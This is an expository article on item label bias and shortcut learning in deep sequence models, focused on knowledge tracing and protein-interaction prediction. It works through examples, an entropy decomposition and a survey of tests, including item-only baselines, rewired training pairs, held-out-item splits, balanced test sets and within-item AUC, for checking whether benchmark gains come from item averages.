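# Shortcut learning from item label bias in deep sequence models, and whether it inflates benchmark gains

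## What is item label bias, and why do models learn it?

In many machine-learning benchmarks, a model predicts a label for a combination of inputs. It may have to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, whether two proteins bind, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an answer fits a picture. One of the inputs usually recurs across many examples. Thousands of students answer the same question, for instance, and the same protein appears in hundreds of pairs. The recurring input is the *item*, and the rest of the input is the *context*. *Item label bias* is an uneven distribution of labels among the examples that contain a given item. If nine in ten students answer a question correctly, a program that always predicts "correct" for that question will be right nine times in ten without using any information about the student.

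Such a program uses a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts labels well on the benchmark without using the *intended signal*. The intended signal is the information in the combination of item and context, which the benchmark is meant to test. Item label bias may raise every model's score on a benchmark. It may also account for one model's improvement over another, but that does not follow from its raising every score.

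### Knowledge tracing and its models

The clearest case is *knowledge tracing*, the task of predicting from a student's past answers whether the student will answer the next question correctly. Online teaching platforms use it to recommend exercises and adapt tests. *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard setup, in which a student's history is a list of pairs (q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), …, each holding a question and a response, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Given the history and a new question, the model estimates the probability that the next response will be 1. Teachers want to know how well the student has mastered skills such as addition or fractions. Researchers can't observe mastery directly, so they grade the models on predicted answers, which a model can get right without estimating mastery well.

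Most recent models for the task are deep sequence models, which are neural networks with several layers that take an ordered list as input. A *recurrent network* reads the list one element at a time and updates its hidden state, a vector of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), an early example, uses a type of recurrent network called an LSTM. A *transformer* processes all the elements together, using attention layers that replace each element with a weighted mixture of the others, with weights that depend on the input. AKT is an attention-based model for knowledge tracing. Both kinds of network can give each question its own *embedding*, a vector learned during training.

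Papers on this topic often report two scores, accuracy and AUC. *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are right. *AUC* is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on the threshold that separates "correct" from "incorrect" predictions, so many researchers prefer it when one label is more common than the other. It does not protect against item label bias, as a small example shows.

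### Three questions, 300 answers

Suppose a hundred students each answer three questions.

| Question | Correct | Incorrect | Majority guess | Guesses that are right | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 90 | 10 | correct | 90 | 0.47 |
| 2 (middling) | 50 | 50 | either | 50 | 1.00 |
| 3 (hard) | 20 | 80 | incorrect | 80 | 0.72 |
| All | 160 | 140 | | 220 | 0.73 on average |

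Always predicting "correct" gives 160 right predictions out of 300, or 53.3%. Predicting the more common outcome for each question gives 220, or 73.3%. This second method is an *item-only baseline*, a predictor that uses only the item and no information about any student.

The AUC of such a table is higher still. Suppose it scores each answer by the question's average, which is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives 160 × 140 = 22,400 pairs. The table orders 18,200 of them properly, counting ties as half, so its AUC is 0.81. But it gives all students the same score on the same question, so its *within-item AUC*, computed separately among the examples of each item and then averaged, is exactly 0.5. All of its ranking ability comes from differences in difficulty between questions. Real data are lopsided too. Cui and colleagues found that most questions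 in three public datasets lean strongly toward either correct or incorrect answers.

Suppose one knowledge-tracing model scores 75% on these data and a newer one scores 77%. Both models could get most of their scores from question averages alone. The two-point difference is the *headline gain*, the improvement over earlier models that a paper reports on the standard test set. It could come from better use of students' histories, better estimates of the question averages, or both. Better estimates matter when many questions have only a handful of answers each.

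### How much of the label the item carries

Information theory gives a way to divide the label into parts. The entropy of a label, H(Y), measures in bits how uncertain the label is before one sees any input; a fair coin has one bit. Write Y for the label. Then

H(Y) = I(Y; item) + I(Y; context | item) + H(Y | item, context)

I(Y; item) is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing the item, so it measures item label bias directly. The middle term is the further reduction from knowing the context as well. The last term is the uncertainty that remains because of lucky guesses, slips, measurement error and anything else the input does not record, and it limits how well any model can do.

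In the example, the overall split is 160 to 140, so H(Y) is 0.997 bits. The uncertainty within the three questions is 0.47, 1.00 and 0.72 bits, for an average of 0.73. The difference, about 0.27 bits, is I(Y; item). Question 2 adds to the average uncertainty but has no label bias.

We can't tell from the counts how the other 0.73 bits divide. If students' histories determined every answer, the middle term would be the full 0.73 bits and a perfect model would reach 100%. The middle term would be zero if the answers to each question were tosses of a weighted coin, and then no model could beat 73.3% except by chance. So a model may score close to the item-only baseline because it missed the intended signal or because the data hold very little of it.

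The middle term is also only an upper bound on the intended signal, because it includes everything the context adds. Some of that involves no matching of student to question, such as the fact that a student gets nearly everything right. The order of the terms matters when item and context overlap. If a platform gives its hard questions mainly to strong students, the question and the student's record contain some of the same information about the answer, and this formula attributes the shared part to the item.

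For a task that contrasts with the three questions, suppose the item and the context are each independently 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the label is 1 only when they differ. Neither input alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it, so the middle term is a full bit. A benchmark like this has no item shortcut, but it is also unusually hard for a neural network to learn, as later experiments confirm for longer inputs.

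### What the bias is not, and where it comes from

Item label bias differs from *class imbalance*, the overall predominance of one label. If students answered each of the three questions correctly 80% of the time, always predicting "correct" would be 80% accurate, the per-question table would do no better, and I(Y; item) would be zero. In the worked example, the labels are almost even overall but heavily biased within questions. Balancing the overall number of correct and incorrect answers therefore does not necessarily reduce item label bias.

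Leakage occurs when training includes information that would not be available at prediction time. The per-question table involves no leakage, because anyone can compute it from the training answers and it remains available when a new student meets an old question. It scores well on the test set because a random split of the data puts the same questions in both parts, with roughly the same averages. In a *held-out-item split*, the test items never occur in training, so the table has no averages for them. Whether this is a fairer test depends on how the model will be used, since a teaching platform gives the same questions to each new class.

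The labels are also correct, since eighty students did fail question 3. Random labelling errors would usually pull a question's average towards one half, and would add to the last term of the decomposition.

The bias has four common sources. First, items really differ, and Cui and colleagues attribute the lopsided answers in knowledge tracing to differences in difficulty. Second, annotators have habits, and people asked to write false statements may reuse the same few words. Third, scientists study some items much more than others, so a famous protein has far more recorded partners than an obscure one. Finally, some databases record only positive cases, which is common in biology, so their users generate negative examples artificially. This can leave one item with mostly positive labels and another with mostly negative ones.

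Collecting more data of the same kind does not help: another thousand answers to question 1 only pin its average down more precisely.

A model does not necessarily use a bias in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make this distinction formally in *UNMASK*. They define a label y as spuriously correlated with an attribute a when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), and they treat the attributes a trained model relies on as a subset of the spuriously correlated ones, to be found by experiment. Their condition describes item label bias when the attribute is the item's identity, but the attributes they studied were surface patterns in text. They edited these patterns out to test whether the predictions changed for two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same collection of sentence pairs. The edits confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa,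 but none on a sentiment task.

### Why training finds the item term first

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a wide range of such failures under one concept. It arranges decision rules in nested sets: rules that fit the training data, the subset that also work on test data from the same distribution, and the smaller subset that still work when the distribution changes. Shortcuts work on test data from the same distribution but fail when it changes. In the paper's toy example, a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and the stars in the training data were always in the top right or bottom left corner. The network learned to classify the pictures by position. A test set with the same arrangement could not expose this, because shape and position gave identical answers on it.

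Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the "Principle of Least Effort", a phrase borrowed from linguistics. In their account, how easy a rule is to learn depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

A model can start learning item label bias from the first training step. Suppose it adds a term b for the question to a term g that depends on question and history together, then converts the sum into a probability. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for b is the predicted probability minus the actual result, summed over all answers to that question. An untrained model predicts about 0.5 everywhere, so the gradient is about 50 − 90 = −40 for question 1, zero for question 2, and 50 − 20 = +30 for question 3.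 Training moves b against the gradient, so b rises for question 1, which is easy, and falls for question 3, which is hard. With g still near zero, b settles where the average prediction equals the average label, at log-odds of 2.2 for question 1 and −1.4 for question 3.

An embedding can store such a number directly, and some models have a dedicated parameter for it. AKT, for example, gives each question a scalar difficulty parameter. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) describes this parameter as controlling how far the question departs from its underlying concept.

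The term g is harder to start learning. The network must extract something useful from the history, such as a run of mistakes on fractions, before it can learn to connect it with what the question requires. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) derived a version of this for a simplified two-layer attention model. One set of weights acts on the input directly, and the other affects the output only through a product with the first. If all weights start at zero, the first set begins to change immediately, while the gradient of the second is initially zero. In simulations, they also trained a three-layer model on synthetic sequences whose elements interacted in groups of up to four. Its loss plateaued at the best value attainable from pairs, then at the best value attainable from triples, before falling further. In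 knowledge tracing, a question and its answer form a pair, and any use of the history requires at least one more element.

Ordinary language models learn in the same order. Rende and colleagues trained a BERT-like transformer on Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial copies of the corpus that preserved interactions only up to a chosen order. For about 20 passes through the data, the losses on the different copies stayed close together. The loss levelled off after some 60 passes on the copies with only low-order interactions, but kept falling on those with high-order interactions. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review several studies in which predictions track single-word frequencies very early in training, then the frequencies of word pairs, then triples. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that early in training, predictions moved towards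 raw word frequencies even for words where that made them worse than random guessing, and that this shift was strongest in LSTMs. The models later moved away from raw frequencies, which are the language-model counterpart of a table of averages.

Recommender systems offer a closer parallel, because they too learn one embedding per item. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) took the matrix of predicted scores for all users and items from three kinds of model on three datasets and split it into its singular components, independent patterns that add up to the whole matrix. The strongest component matched item popularity almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more. It also grew first, and the recommendations favored popular items most heavily early in training, then less so later, though the bias did not disappear. Popularity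 here is the number of recorded interactions, so it is proportional to an item's average in a table that marks each user-item pair 1 if an interaction was recorded and 0 if not, although a 0 may mean only that the user never saw the item. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) also points out that, for a general distribution of popularity, the strongest component alone need not align with it.

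Some knowledge-tracing models learn question averages poorly. Yan, Tang and Shimada (2026), in *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing*, report that trained models make systematic errors on individual questions, partly because their architectures have too little capacity for question-specific information. They add a per-question correction after training. If an older model has learned the averages imperfectly, a newer one can therefore beat it on a benchmark by learning them better, without being any better at tracing students' knowledge.

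### Shortcut features in theory and in small experiments

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies both which features a network learns first and which it keeps. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a mathematical description of how a very wide network's outputs change during training. The kernel splits the output into separate components, each with an eigenvalue λ. With squared-error loss, the error along a component shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time, so the network learns components with large eigenvalues faster. For a linear network on clustered data, the paper shows that larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns a shortcut earlier if most training examples share it.

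The larger cluster also keeps more weight at the end of training. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, the final weight on a cluster's direction has magnitude πm / (V + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and V = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09, a ratio of about five to one. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Imbalanced data therefore do lasting harm when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as different students' answers to one question surely do. Penalising large outputs, a remedy aimed at an earlier explanation of shortcut learning, did not remove the effect.

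The proofs cover only linear networks. To check a more realistic case, Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on photographs of birds and of celebrities. They found that the shortcut labels aligned better with the kernel's leading components than the true labels did. This alignment is informative, but the shortcut labels' agreement with the network's predictions is not, because they chose the labels by inspecting those predictions. The argument also fits item label bias only loosely, because a benchmark with ten thousand questions has ten thousand small clusters. It applies best to items that occur often.

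Small artificial tasks allow more control. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, separates two properties of a feature: *predictivity*, how often it agrees with the label, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Each feature is a parity, which depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Larger subsets are harder to learn. In one experiment, five easy features each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, harder one always did. With 8,000 training examples, both a transformer and a plain multi-layer network fit the data with about 99.9% accuracy, but had trouble using the perfect feature once it spanned ten bits or more. When the easy features were two bits long, the trouble began once the perfect feature spanned fourteen. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the plain network improved, but the transformer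 often did worse.

Models can abandon an early shortcut when the intended rule is not too hard and the data are plentiful. In Paren's experiments with just two features, one of them right 85% of the time, both networks came to use the better feature in every setting once they had at least 80,000 examples. The contrast between architectures should be treated with some caution, since the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Still, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) also describes transformers as biased towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips, and finds that this bias limits which rules they can learn from noisy inputs.

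Data imbalance sometimes helps. Chou and Hoang (*When Data Imbalance Helps*, 2026) trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gave the right label, then tested the models on examples where it always gave the wrong one. A run counted as a success if it reached 100% accuracy on that test at any checkpoint. The table shows the number of successes out of 30 runs for each setting.

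| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

One-layer networks relied on the shortcut, as the usual account predicts, but two-layer networks did best when the shortcut was strongest. Chou and Hoang attribute this to *shortcut saturation*. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the misclassified minority dominates it. A network with a second layer can then learn the true rule.

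On Question 1, for example, a model that predicts the average makes an error of 0.1 on each of the 90 correct answers and 0.9 on each of the 10 incorrect ones, nine times as much per example. Chou and Hoang measured a ratio of 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head networks at 90%, which is consistent with a network relying on the shortcut, and a mean of 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head networks, with wide variation. But the model's errors total 9 on the correct answers and 9 on the incorrect ones, and they cancel because they have opposite signs. Changing the item term therefore can't improve the predictions further, and any improvement must come from something in the context that separates the 10 incorrect answers from the 90 correct ones.

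The finding is limited in several ways. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information, so runs that failed there did so because the rule was hard to learn. On an easier version of the task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in every run, even on balanced data. Under stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs at 90% succeeded at some point, but 15 of those later fell back. On a variant with three labels and the largest number as the shortcut, the advantage of depth reversed, and a one-layer network did best, at 50%. Chou and Hoang did not test the proposed mechanism by intervening on it.

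A more important difference from knowledge tracing than size is that their sum rule has no exceptions, so every example the shortcut gets wrong carries usable information about the rule. In knowledge tracing, some of the ten students who missed the easy question lacked the skill and others slipped. Only the histories of those who lacked the skill contain evidence a model could learn from.

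## Which tests show that a model is using it?

Counting the labels in a dataset is enough to measure item label bias, but finding out whether a trained model relies on it takes an experiment. Seven tests are in use. For each one, it is easy to work out how a model that had learned only item averages would score. A real model's score is harder to interpret, because a model that uses the context can sometimes get the same result.

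### The item-only baseline

The easiest test is to measure how high a model can score from the item alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general method, which is to cut every training and test example down to one part of the input, then train a new model from scratch and test it. When that part is the identity of a question, the new model can be the table of question averages.

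Raw averages are unreliable for rare items. A question with two answers, both correct, would get an average of 100%. Smoothing corrects for this:

estimate = (correct + a × global rate) / (n + a)

Here n is the number of training answers to the question, "correct" is how many were right, the global rate is the share of right answers across all questions, and *a* is a constant the researcher chooses. This is equivalent to adding *a* imaginary answers to every question, correct at the global rate. With *a* = 10 and the global rate of 53.3% from the three-question example, the question with two correct answers out of two gets (2 + 5.33) / 12 = 0.61, while Question 1, with 90 out of 100, only moves from 0.90 to 0.87. A question with no training answers gets the global rate. Smoothing matters more in datasets with few answers per question. Of the datasets that Cui and colleagues used, ASSIST09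 has about 16 answers per question and ASSIST17 has 298. A careless choice of *a* weakens the baseline and makes every other model look better by comparison.

When both members of a pair recur in the dataset, the baseline can use the average label of each. *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction* (Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline that learns what share of each protein's pairs are positive. A baseline can also use other fields of a dataset. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) tested a classifier that received only the subject label of each article in a popular collection of real and fake news. The classifier got every article right because the real and fake articles shared no subject labels.

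A model that used only item averages would score about as well as the table, but a model with the same score may be working quite differently. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for the cause of a failure, splits the difference in accuracy between a judge and a simple predictor into gains, the examples only the judge gets right, and losses, the examples only the predictor gets right. The difference can be zero even when there are many of both. Some researchers score models only on the examples a simple rule gets wrong, which counts the gains and ignores the losses. In the three-question example, a program that always gave the opposite of the table's guess would get all 80 of those examples right and the other 220 wrong.

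### The dispute over partial-input baselines

Researchers in natural language inference have argued most about what such baselines prove. In this task a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The baseline is a hypothesis-only model, which does not receive the premise. Whole hypotheses seldom recur, so the recurring items are mostly words and phrases.

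Some researchers had treated the failure of a partial-input baseline as a sign that a dataset was sound. Feng and colleagues built counterexamples from SNLI, a large inference dataset. They made three copies of each example, one for each label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model then sees identical inputs with conflicting labels and can't beat chance, while a full model can get the label from the premise alone. A premise-only baseline would reveal this shortcut, so they built another version with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Each label had three combinations of code words, and neither word alone predicted the label.

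Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A classifier built on BERT reached 88.3% accuracy with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. They regard the noun as an artifact because it appears useless to people, but some of their own examples make that debatable. For instance, the noun "train" makes it a fair guess that a boy is playing with toys. Even so, the artificial datasets are enough to establish the logical point.

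Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, challenged the inference that a model ignores the premise if a baseline succeeds without it. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct labels, leaving the hypotheses alone. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox in a green field, and in the new one she is on its back in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises, so it would get at least one wrong.

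RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, labelled about 73% of 300 edited examples correctly and did slightly better on another 300 from a related task. The word-counting model scored 16% and 24% on the same two sets. This suggests RoBERTa was using the premise, but the paper's title claims more than its results support. RoBERTa's accuracy was only 42% when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment, and in a small group of examples from the related task it still predicted the old label with confidence. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more cautiously that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs".

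Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that a partial-input baseline is a different model from the one being tested. Deleting the premise at test time doesn't solve this, because a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when given only half of one. They replaced the premise with one from another random example and counted how often a prediction other than "neutral" changed. Models changed at least 97% of these predictions on RTE, a small inference dataset, and 47% to 82% on MNLI, a larger one. In reading comprehension, partial-input baselines were strong but the full models nearly always reacted to the swap, so the baseline's strength was a poor guide to whether the full model relied on partial input.

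Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to the MNLI training data of one model, T5-large, the share of predictions that changed after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy stayed at 89.3%. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would still pass the swap test, because random pairs share few. The test also assumes that random pairs are unrelated, which was false so often in SNLI that Elazar and colleagues left that dataset out. Their findings and Srikanth and Rudinger's therefore come from different data and don't contradict each other.

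### Changing the training data

A more direct approach is to remove the intended signal from the training data, keep the item averages, and train the same kind of model again. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, for models that predict whether a small molecule binds to a protein. These models read the molecule as a string of characters describing its chemical structure, and the protein as a sequence of amino acids. The researchers reassigned the strings and sequences at random but kept the positive and negative labels of every molecule and protein. Each one therefore kept its *degree ratio*, k⁺ / (k⁺ + k⁻), where k⁺ is its number of binding pairs in the training data and k⁻ its number of non-binding pairs. For example, a molecule with one binding pair and two non-binding pairs has a ratio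 of 0.33.

After the shuffle, each string still identifies one molecule but describes the chemistry of another. Each molecule must keep its new string in the test pairs, or a model that had memorised averages would look up the wrong average. A model that used only averages would then score the same as before, and one that used chemistry would score lower.

A model whose score doesn't change may still be using something other than averages, because the shuffle preserves the list of which molecule binds to which protein. If two proteins share many binding partners, the model can use that overlap, rather than chemistry or averages, to guess that a new partner of one will also bind to the other.

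To test for this shortcut, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) rewired the training data in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*. They randomly reassigned the interacting pairs, keeping each protein's number of partners the same on average, and left the test set unchanged. If A interacts with B and C with D, the rewired data might pair A with D and C with B. Protein A still has one positive pair, but that pair has no biological meaning. A model that used only each protein's average label should lose little accuracy on the real test pairs. Bernett and colleagues take a small drop as support for the shortcut and a large drop as a sign that the model had learned something more. An equivalent test in knowledge tracing would shuffle the answers to each question among the students who answered it.

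Rewiring does not change the proteins' sequences, so sequence similarity still helps. A protein similar to one with many partners probably has many partners too. A high score after rewiring also need not come from averages. SPRINT, which compares sequences and does not use the number of partners, still scored well on the larger rewired datasets, and Bernett and colleagues could not fully explain why. A large drop in score is ambiguous as well, because the model is trained on the false pairs that rewiring creates, and these may interfere with whatever else it learns.

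Shuffling and rewiring both produce a new model, as the item-only baseline does. Without the intended signal, a network may rely more on averages than it otherwise would. But the architecture, training procedure and input format stay the same, so these tests show more directly than a table of averages what that kind of model learns. If the score doesn't change, the real chemistry or the real pairs added nothing measurable to it.

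### Testing on new items

In a held-out-item split, the smoothed table gives every new question the global rate, so its AUC is 0.5.

Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sort test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither occur in the training data, and recommend a separate score for each class. In their yeast and human data, over 99% of the test pairs in an ordinary random split consisted of two familiar proteins, but such pairs make up only 19.2% of all possible human protein pairs. The usual score is fine for researchers who care only about familiar proteins, but it barely measures performance on pairs that include a new one.

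A model's score may fall on new items for several reasons. Park and Marcotte attribute the differences between their classes only "partly" to proteins' uneven representation among positive and negative training pairs. New items may be inherently harder. The model also loses legitimate knowledge of the particular item, such as how a given protein tends to interact, as Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues note. The training set also shrinks, because every pair that involves a test protein must be removed. To keep the training sets similar in size, Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues divided the data into 50 parts for the held-out split and three for the random split, which left about 7,700 and 7,500 training pairs respectively.

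The mix of labels can change too. Verma trained a fake-news classifier on some topics and tested it on others, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original proportions of real and fake, F1 was 0.94. Average precision, which measures ranking and needs no threshold, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. So the model got worse at telling real from fake, but by much less than the first F1 score suggested.

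A model can score well on new proteins and still be using the shortcut, because the training data may contain near-duplicates of a test protein that have the same label bias. Bernett and colleagues therefore also divided the proteins into two groups with as little similarity between them as possible, then trained on pairs within one group and tested on pairs within the other. This split blocks more of the shortcut, but it also makes the test proteins less like the training proteins, so a drop in score is harder to interpret.

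### Taking the average out of the score

The remaining tests keep the trained model and change how researchers score it. A *balanced test set* contains each label equally often for every item. For the three questions, it might contain 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers to Question 1, all 100 answers to Question 2, and 20 of each kind for Question 3. The table of averages then predicts exactly half of the 160 answers correctly, and its AUC is 0.5. Cui and colleagues proposed such test sets for knowledge tracing because, in their view, the original ones don't reflect how well a model understands students' knowledge.

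Balancing pairs takes more care because each pair counts towards two items. *Predicting the Fission Yeast Protein Interaction Network* (2012) starts with 204 interacting pairs and makes negative examples by randomly re-pairing the same proteins. It keeps the number of pairs for each protein the same and excludes any new pair with a documented interaction.

A lower score on a balanced set doesn't prove that a model ignored the context. A model that properly combines a question's average with a student's history will also lose accuracy, because the averages it learned no longer hold. Ravuru and Srivastava use similar evidence from text only to screen candidate cues for their editing test. They check whether a classifier favors a label when a cue for it is present but the label is wrong, and something that accompanies the cue could be causing that preference.

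Balancing also faces an objection in principle. *Revisiting the negative example sampling problem for predicting protein-protein interactions* (2011) argues that training samples may be biased if that helps a model learn, but test samples should represent the whole population. It also argues that a protein's general tendency to interact, along with its sequence, contributes to good predictions. On that view, a balanced test set removes some of the information a useful model should use.

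*Within-item AUC* avoids the problem of outdated averages. Adding a constant to the model's score for every answer to Question 1 leaves this AUC unchanged, so a model that combines averages with context isn't penalized for using the averages, while the table of averages still scores 0.5. Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues similarly calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient for each protein and then average the results, giving more weight to proteins with more test pairs. This coefficient measures agreement between predicted and actual labels and is 0 for random guessing. It depends on a decision threshold, so an item's average can still affect it, but they note that AUC could be averaged in the same way.

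Neither version can score an item whose test examples all have the same label, so the most lopsided items are left out. In the yeast data that Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues used, 356 of 2,497 proteins had only positive or only negative pairs. A result above 0.5 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some students do better than others on almost everything, and a model that had learned only each student's overall average would rank the answers to a single question better than chance. With protein pairs, a model could do the same using the partner's average.

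*Residual scoring* removes both averages. For each example, the researcher computes

residual = label − item average − context average + overall average

and treats the model's predictions in the same way, then measures how well the two sets of residuals agree. For a model that used only item averages, or only the sum of item and context averages, the prediction residuals are all zero. The method suits numerical labels such as the strength of a cell's response to a drug.

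When labels are yes-or-no, subtracting the averages can leave residuals that still depend on them. Suppose a student answers 93% of questions correctly, 93% of students answer a particular question correctly, and the overall rate is 81%. Adding the averages predicts 93 + 93 − 81 = 105%, which is impossible. If the true chance is 98%, the residual averages −7 points, and a model could predict that from the two averages without matching this student's skills to this question. Working in log-odds reduces the problem. Residuals are also noisy when items have few examples, and the subtraction removes a student's general ability, which a teacher may well want a model to estimate.

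| Test | Question answered | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Item-only baseline | How high a score can item averages produce by themselves? | A model with the same score may get different examples right |
| Shuffled item features | Does the score depend on the items' real features? | The retrained model can still learn from which items pair with which |
| Rewired training pairs | Does the score depend on the real training pairs? | Similar items share tendencies, and false pairs may disrupt learning |
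| Held-out-item split | Does the score hold up on items absent from training? | New items may be harder, or may resemble old ones |
| Balanced test set | Does the model beat chance when each item's labels are even? | Models that combine averages with context properly also lose accuracy |
| Within-item AUC | Can the model rank examples of the same item? | Averages of the context, such as a student's overall success rate |
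| Residual scoring | Does the model predict anything beyond the two averages? | The averages may not combine by simple addition |

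## How much of a knowledge-tracing score comes from the question alone?

Cui and colleagues applied two of these tests, the item-only baseline and the balanced test set, to knowledge tracing. On their three datasets, predicting the usual answer to each question gives an AUC between 0.68 and 0.70, and the deep models they tested average between 0.71 and 0.76. The meaning of that gap depends on each model's inputs, because some versions of these models are not given the question's identity.

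### Where the question enters each model

Teaching platforms usually tag each question with one or more *concepts*, the skills it requires, such as addition or subtraction. A platform may have thousands of questions but only a hundred or so concepts, so many models work with concepts instead of questions.

*Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Badran and Preisach, 2025) describes the original DKT as discarding the questions and reading a list of concepts and responses. After each step, DKT computes σ(Wh + b), where h is the LSTM's hidden state, W and b are learned, and σ turns numbers into probabilities. This gives one probability per concept, and DKT's prediction for the next question is the probability for that question's concept. Since b has one number per concept, it can store how often students get each concept right, but not how often they get a particular question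 right.

DKVMN (dynamic key-value memory network) keeps two tables of numbers. One describes the concepts and stays fixed after training, while the other describes the student's mastery and changes after every answer. To make a prediction, the network compares the next question with the first table to select which parts of the second to read. Sources disagree about its input. Badran and Preisach say the original implementation uses questions and ignores concepts, while Yan and colleagues class DKVMN with skill-level models.

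AKT uses both. It represents question q with concept c as

e_c + μ_q · d_c

where e_c is a vector for the concept, d_c is a vector for the ways questions on that concept can vary, and μ_q is the question's difficulty parameter, which can store its average. One attention-based encoder processes the questions and another processes the questions together with the responses. A third component then retrieves the parts of the student's past that bear on the next question, giving less weight to older answers.

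Cui and colleagues took their versions of the three models from a public software library. *pyKT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the library, recommends training on concepts and then averaging the predictions for all of a question's concepts. Cui and colleagues do not make clear whether their plain DKT and DKVMN received question identities. If DKT received only concepts, it could not have memorised question averages, but it could still have learned that some concepts are easier than others.

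### What the question majority scores

Two of the three datasets come from ASSISTments, a free online tutoring platform. ASSIST09 contains maths exercises from the 2009–10 school year, and ASSIST17 comes from a 2017 data-mining competition. The third dataset, EdNet, has more than 130 million interactions from Santa, a commercial AI tutor. Cui and colleagues sampled 5,000 EdNet students at random. They removed questions without concepts and students with fewer than three answers, then held out 20% of the students for testing. The same questions therefore appear in training and testing, answered by different students.

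Their baseline predicts whichever outcome was more common for that question in training. They show the deep models' scores on the standard test only in a chart, but they report each model's score on the balanced test and the average drop from the standard test. The averages for DKT, DKVMN and AKT in this table are the sums of those two numbers.

| | ASSIST09 | ASSIST17 | EdNet |
|---|---|---|---|
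| Students, in thousands | 3.9 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Questions, in thousands | 17.7 | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Answers per question | 16 | 298 | 49 |
| Accuracy, question baseline | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy, average of three deep models | 71.7% | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| AUC, question baseline | 0.684 | 0.678 | 0.702 |
| AUC, average of three deep models | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.711 |

On the two ASSISTments datasets, the deep models beat the baseline by four or five percentage points in accuracy and by 0.07 or 0.08 in AUC. On EdNet they beat it by only 0.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.008 in AUC, so the students' histories added almost nothing to the average score.

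The AUC rows are better evidence of item label bias than the accuracy rows. Cui and colleagues do not report the overall share of correct answers. If it were about two thirds, a program that always predicted "correct" would be about as accurate as the baseline. But that program's AUC would be 0.5, so the baseline's AUC of 0.68 to 0.70 must come from differences between questions.

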